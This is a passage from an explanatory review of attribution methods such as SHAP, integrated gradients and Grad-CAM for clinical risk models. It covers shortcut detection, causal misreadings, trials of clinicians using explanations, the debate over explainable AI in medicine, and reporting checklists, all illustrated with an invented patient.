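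| Finding shortcuts and data errors | What this network responds to | A reference or smoothing that hides the faulty input |
| Checking plausibility | What this network responds to, for comparison with medical knowledge | An accurate network can look wrong, and a faulty one can look right |
| Explaining one score at the bedside | How this patient differs from a stated reference | The choice of reference |
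| Suggesting hypotheses | A pattern that other networks and other patients share | Disagreement between retrained networks |
| Choosing treatment | What an intervention would do to the patient | Confounding |

A nurse who wants to understand one score needs to know which reference the attribution used, because the invented patient's heart-rate bar changes sign when the reference switches from a typical patient to an all-zero input. No attribution computed from the network alone is enough for choosing treatment.

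### Shortcuts and plausible charts

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the illness. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, a November 2026 paper, describes a probable case. The model searches Chinese hospital notes for reasons to protect a patient against stress ulcers, which can bleed in people who are severely ill. The researchers ranked the words it relied on by SHAP value and compared the top ten with a medical guideline. Most, such as "bleeding" and "trauma", made sense. But the list also included "meniscus injury", a tear in the cartilage of the knee, which the researchers marked as a possible artefact.

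The model may have learnt that notes with this phrase usually had a positive label, perhaps because they came from the same ward. A developer could check by deleting the phrase from the notes and rerunning the model, then testing the model at another hospital. The model used boosted trees, but a developer could use gradients to look for shortcuts in a neural network in the same way. Finding one shortcut does not rule out others further down the list.

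Showing that a model is sound is much harder than finding a fault in it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Integrated gradients and SHAP both suggested that the network relied heavily on past insulin doses, often for a different injection from the one it was predicting. For some types of insulin, blood glucose hardly seemed to matter. The researchers concluded that the explanation methods needed improvement.

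One method estimates contributions by regression and penalises any contribution that breaks a medical rule. In one patient, staff had cut the lunchtime dose from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, whereas the explanation produced with the rules showed it raising the dose. Specialists judged 74% of the items in the new explanations to be fully correct, up from 53% in the original ones.

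However, the rules changed only the explanation, so the dosing network still recommended the same dose. If the network responded to that rise in glucose by lowering the dose, the new chart would hide a dangerous fault. A rule could instead correct an error in the estimated contributions, but specialists' approval doesn't show which has happened. Another rule reduces the emphasis on missing records, although a network may well have learnt a hospital's habits from them.

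A chart can also be plausible and accurate while the model's predictions are poor. Heart rate is a sensible predictor of death after surgery, but a raw output of 90% from PRIME-MoE corresponded to a death rate of only about 4%. Conversely, an accurate model can have an implausible chart. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) proposes failing a model if its main explanations depend mostly on predictors with no plausible mechanism. That rule might reject a network that uses age only to correct blood-pressure readings, even if its predictions are excellent.

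### Suggesting hypotheses

Some researchers use attributions to look for medical knowledge that a network may have learned. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021) used a version of Grad-CAM to show how a network measured the heights and intervals of an electrocardiogram (ECG), and gave an example of using the resulting maps to develop a new ECG feature.

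*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026) argues that reviewers should judge such exploratory work by whether its patterns are stable, reproducible and interpretable, rather than by predictive accuracy. Komatsu recommends comparing several models, putting bootstrap intervals on the feature rankings, and testing any resulting hypothesis on independent data. Comparing models matters because attributions from ECG networks that differed only in their random starting weights often agreed only moderately. But stability is not enough, because if the phrase "meniscus injury" is a shortcut in the hospital notes, every model trained on those notes may learn it.

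### How causal readings enter medical papers

Medical authors can imply a causal effect without using the word "cause". *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed 66 observational studies published in 2020 and 2021 in *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and their associated journals. Of these, 59 used the term "risk factor" in the text, but the reviewers had searched for the term, so the count doesn't show how common it is in medicine. Some authors gave the term a causal meaning, although *JAMA*, for example, allows causal language only for randomised trials.

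Reinhammar and Waernbaum describe three ways in which this happened:

- Some authors used the term for a known cause, such as sugary snacks in a study of tooth decay in young children.
- Some treated a risk factor as something to act on. A study of people with multiple sclerosis found no statistically significant association between their drugs and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this supported continuing the drugs.
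- Some implied that one event leads to another. A study of planned caesarean sections stated that more of these operations would inevitably mean more newborns with a temporary breathing problem.

Only three of the articles included a diagram of the assumed causes. The review covers risk-factor studies in general, and there seems to be no comparable count of causal readings in papers on explainable AI. The closest figures come from a review of explainable AI in cardiology, which *ECG-XPLAIM* summarises. In that review, 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations, and 37% compared them with earlier literature, which mainly tests whether the explanations are plausible.

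*An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction*, published in April 2026, calls age and blood pressure "protective factors" in one patient's SHAP chart and suggests that such charts could help explain lifestyle interventions to patients. The bars mean only that this patient's age and blood pressure lowered the prediction relative to the model's baseline, not that growing older or having higher blood pressure would protect anyone. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, an October 2026 paper on fertility treatment, is much better worded. It warns that a high SHAP importance is not evidence that changing a variable would change the chance of a live birth.

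Sarpong and Commey list further misreadings from published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's contribution. This is wrong even as a description of the network. The invented patient's lactate contributes +3.0, but raising it from 5 to 6 would leave the log-odds unchanged.

### What happens when clinicians see explanations

Doctors generally say they want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses that came with explanations.

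Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust improved in 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured it, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34, but only two of the six studies that tested safety found a benefit. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as low risk of bias. Some studies also compared explained AI with no AI at all, so any improvement they found could have come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

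Three experiments separate the two by comparing AI alone with AI plus an explanation.

| Task and type of explanation | Clinicians | AI alone | AI with explanation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, SmoothGrad | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct | No |
| Insulin doses, contributions with medical rules | 8 clinicians | Average error of 1.01 units | Average error of 0.89 units | No |
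| Melanoma, dermatologist-style explanations | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% balanced accuracy | 82.7% balanced accuracy | Yes |

The neurosurgeons each read 25 scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding the map raised it only slightly further. When the map prompted them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

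In the insulin experiment, He and colleagues gave clinicians 40 cases and compared their doses with those of an expert panel. The clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.8 out of 10 with AI alone to 8.5 with the explanation. They always saw the explained version last, after working on the same cases twice, so practice may account for part of any improvement. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the features. The shuffled explanations weakened the benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior doctors.

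Junior doctors had also gained the most accuracy from the proper explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a similar 2023 result in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. Less experienced clinicians may therefore be the most vulnerable to bad explanations as well as the most likely to gain from good ones.

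The melanoma result from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (May 2025) is the best evidence of the three that an explanation can help beyond the prediction alone. But 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same. The explanations were also designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result does not show that an ordinary heat map would help.

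Evidence from routine care is scarce and mixed. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 45 emergency physicians who received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

A randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. Participants diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians'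 baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The biased models' explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A developer looking for shortcuts might have noticed this pattern across many patients, but the explanations did not help clinicians, who were diagnosing one patient at a time.

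More accurate attributions might not solve this. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a later experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so errors in an attribution method could not explain the failure. Other information on the screen can also cause over-reliance. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases and found that high AI confidence scores increased trust but reduced diagnostic accuracy.

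Explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or an altered image that would change the diagnosis, may work better. Ud Din and colleagues found that their benefits were more consistent, but the largest of these studies used 118 participants who were not medical experts. By contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2024 radiography study in which explanations based on features of the individual image helped radiologists more than explanations based on typical examples.

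There is less evidence about how attributions affect clinicians' decisions when they read electrocardiograms. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) cites a 2024 usability study in which attribution maps scored about 0.66 for usefulness on a scale from −3 to +3. It calls for randomised studies that compare AI alone with AI plus explanations and measure accuracy, confidence and how often clinicians override errors. Hospital risk scores need such studies too, since most existing evidence comes from images. Of the existing studies, the insulin experiment is the most similar to showing clinicians a chart of lactate and heart rate, but it had only eight clinicians.

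### The dispute over explanation in medicine

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, made an influential case against relying on them for individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise that case before answering it. By their summary, explanations may help people study a model across many patients, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, and so relies on intuition. For example, a heat map that highlights a kidney does not show whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same area.

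The best reply is that this problem mostly concerns images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning but blood glucose in a patient's record does. Cinà and colleagues point out that a clinician can see which measurements influenced a prediction and notice if the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. This is an advantage of charts based on health records, but readers still need to know the reference, and a familiar label such as "vasopressor" may make them more likely to misread the attribution as causal.

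*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, January 2026; online October 2025) argues that trust in a model should come from rigorous validation and from studies of its effect on medical decisions. Its main concern about explanations is that people find it hard not to read them causally. People may then trust a poor model because its explanation fits their beliefs, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge.

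However, validation can miss a shortcut that is also present in the test data. A model that detects a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it could score well at every hospital that treats patients before taking the X-ray, but fail on untreated patients. Looking at what the model responds to could reveal the fault sooner. Cinà and colleagues accept that thorough validation is essential, but argue that validation alone can't prevent loss of control. They add that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial.

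They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors use without knowing how they work. They note that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need some understanding of how complex equipment can fail.

The *JAMA* trial is the strongest evidence against Cinà and colleagues' case for showing explanations to clinicians, because the clinicians still made more errors even though the explanations revealed the fault. To address misuse in general, Cinà and colleagues recommend better training and design. They argue that researchers' frequent misuse of p-values is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. That is fair, but hospitals would still need evidence that the training works. Discarding implausible models early is also risky, because some of them may be accurate.

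The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want thorough validation, and Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations are generally not evidence of causal effects. Their arguments are more convincing for developers looking for faults than for clinicians who have to act on a single score.

### Reporting an attribution

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers who follow it should report where their data came from, how they prepared the data and built the model, and how well the model performed. Performance includes how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, whether its predicted risks match observed rates, and whether it is clinically useful. The guideline also covers fairness and the sharing of data and code.

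Zhang and colleagues say the checklist focuses on methodological completeness rather than on how a model is interpreted. They also say that items 12e and 14 require explanation, but elsewhere they describe item 12e as covering performance. A paper could therefore report its model thoroughly and still omit what a reader needs to interpret an attribution chart.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for that purpose, but it is not an agreed standard. The table applies it to the invented patient.

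| Item | What to report | Entry for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training and output explained | Three-input network, not trained on patients; log-odds |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | Lactate, heart rate and vasopressor; signed, not grouped |
| 3 | Reference | Lactate 1.5, heart rate 80, no vasopressor |
| 4 | What an absent feature means | The reference's value replaces the patient's |
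| 5 | Path or sampling method | Straight line with 300 points |
| 6 | Axioms that hold or fail | Completeness and implementation invariance hold |
| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | Lactate gets 2.99 instead of 3.0; no random sampling |
| 8 | Sanity checks | None, because the network has no learned weights |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Resetting lactate to 1.5 lowers the log-odds by 3.0; an error of 0.1 in lactate changes no contribution |
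| 10 | Known failure modes | Signs depend on the reference; contributions are not slopes or treatment effects |

The checklist has no separate item for retraining, which matters most when researchers use attributions to suggest hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating SHAP on 1,000 bootstrap samples or with several random seeds, and flagging models whose top features change substantially. This tests the effect of retraining only if the developer trains a new network for each sample or seed.

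Sarpong and Commey also suggest a procedure for when two methods disagree. Researchers should first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their references and their treatment of absent features, and then measure the approximation error in each. They should report a real disagreement only if none of these explains the difference.

A bad report for the invented patient might read:

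> The patient has a 90% risk of death, caused mainly by high lactate and the vasopressor. The slow heart rate is protective. Stopping the vasopressor would lower the risk to 80%.

This names neither the method nor the reference, and it presents contributions to a prediction as causes of death. The 80% is only the network's output with the drug input switched off. A better version is:

> The network predicts a 90% risk of death for this patient, compared with 20% for a reference patient with a lactate of 1.5, a heart rate of 80 and no vasopressor. Integrated gradients along a straight line divides the 3.6 difference in log-odds into +3.0 for lactate, −0.2 for heart rate and +0.8 for the vasopressor. These contributions describe the network's output, not the effects of treatment. The vasopressor's contribution may be positive because doctors give the drug to sicker patients.

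A bedside screen has less room, but it can still name the comparison and warn against the most dangerous misreading:

> Predicted risk is higher than a typical patient's, mainly because of lactate (5 compared with 1.5) and vasopressor use. This does not show what would happen if treatment changed.
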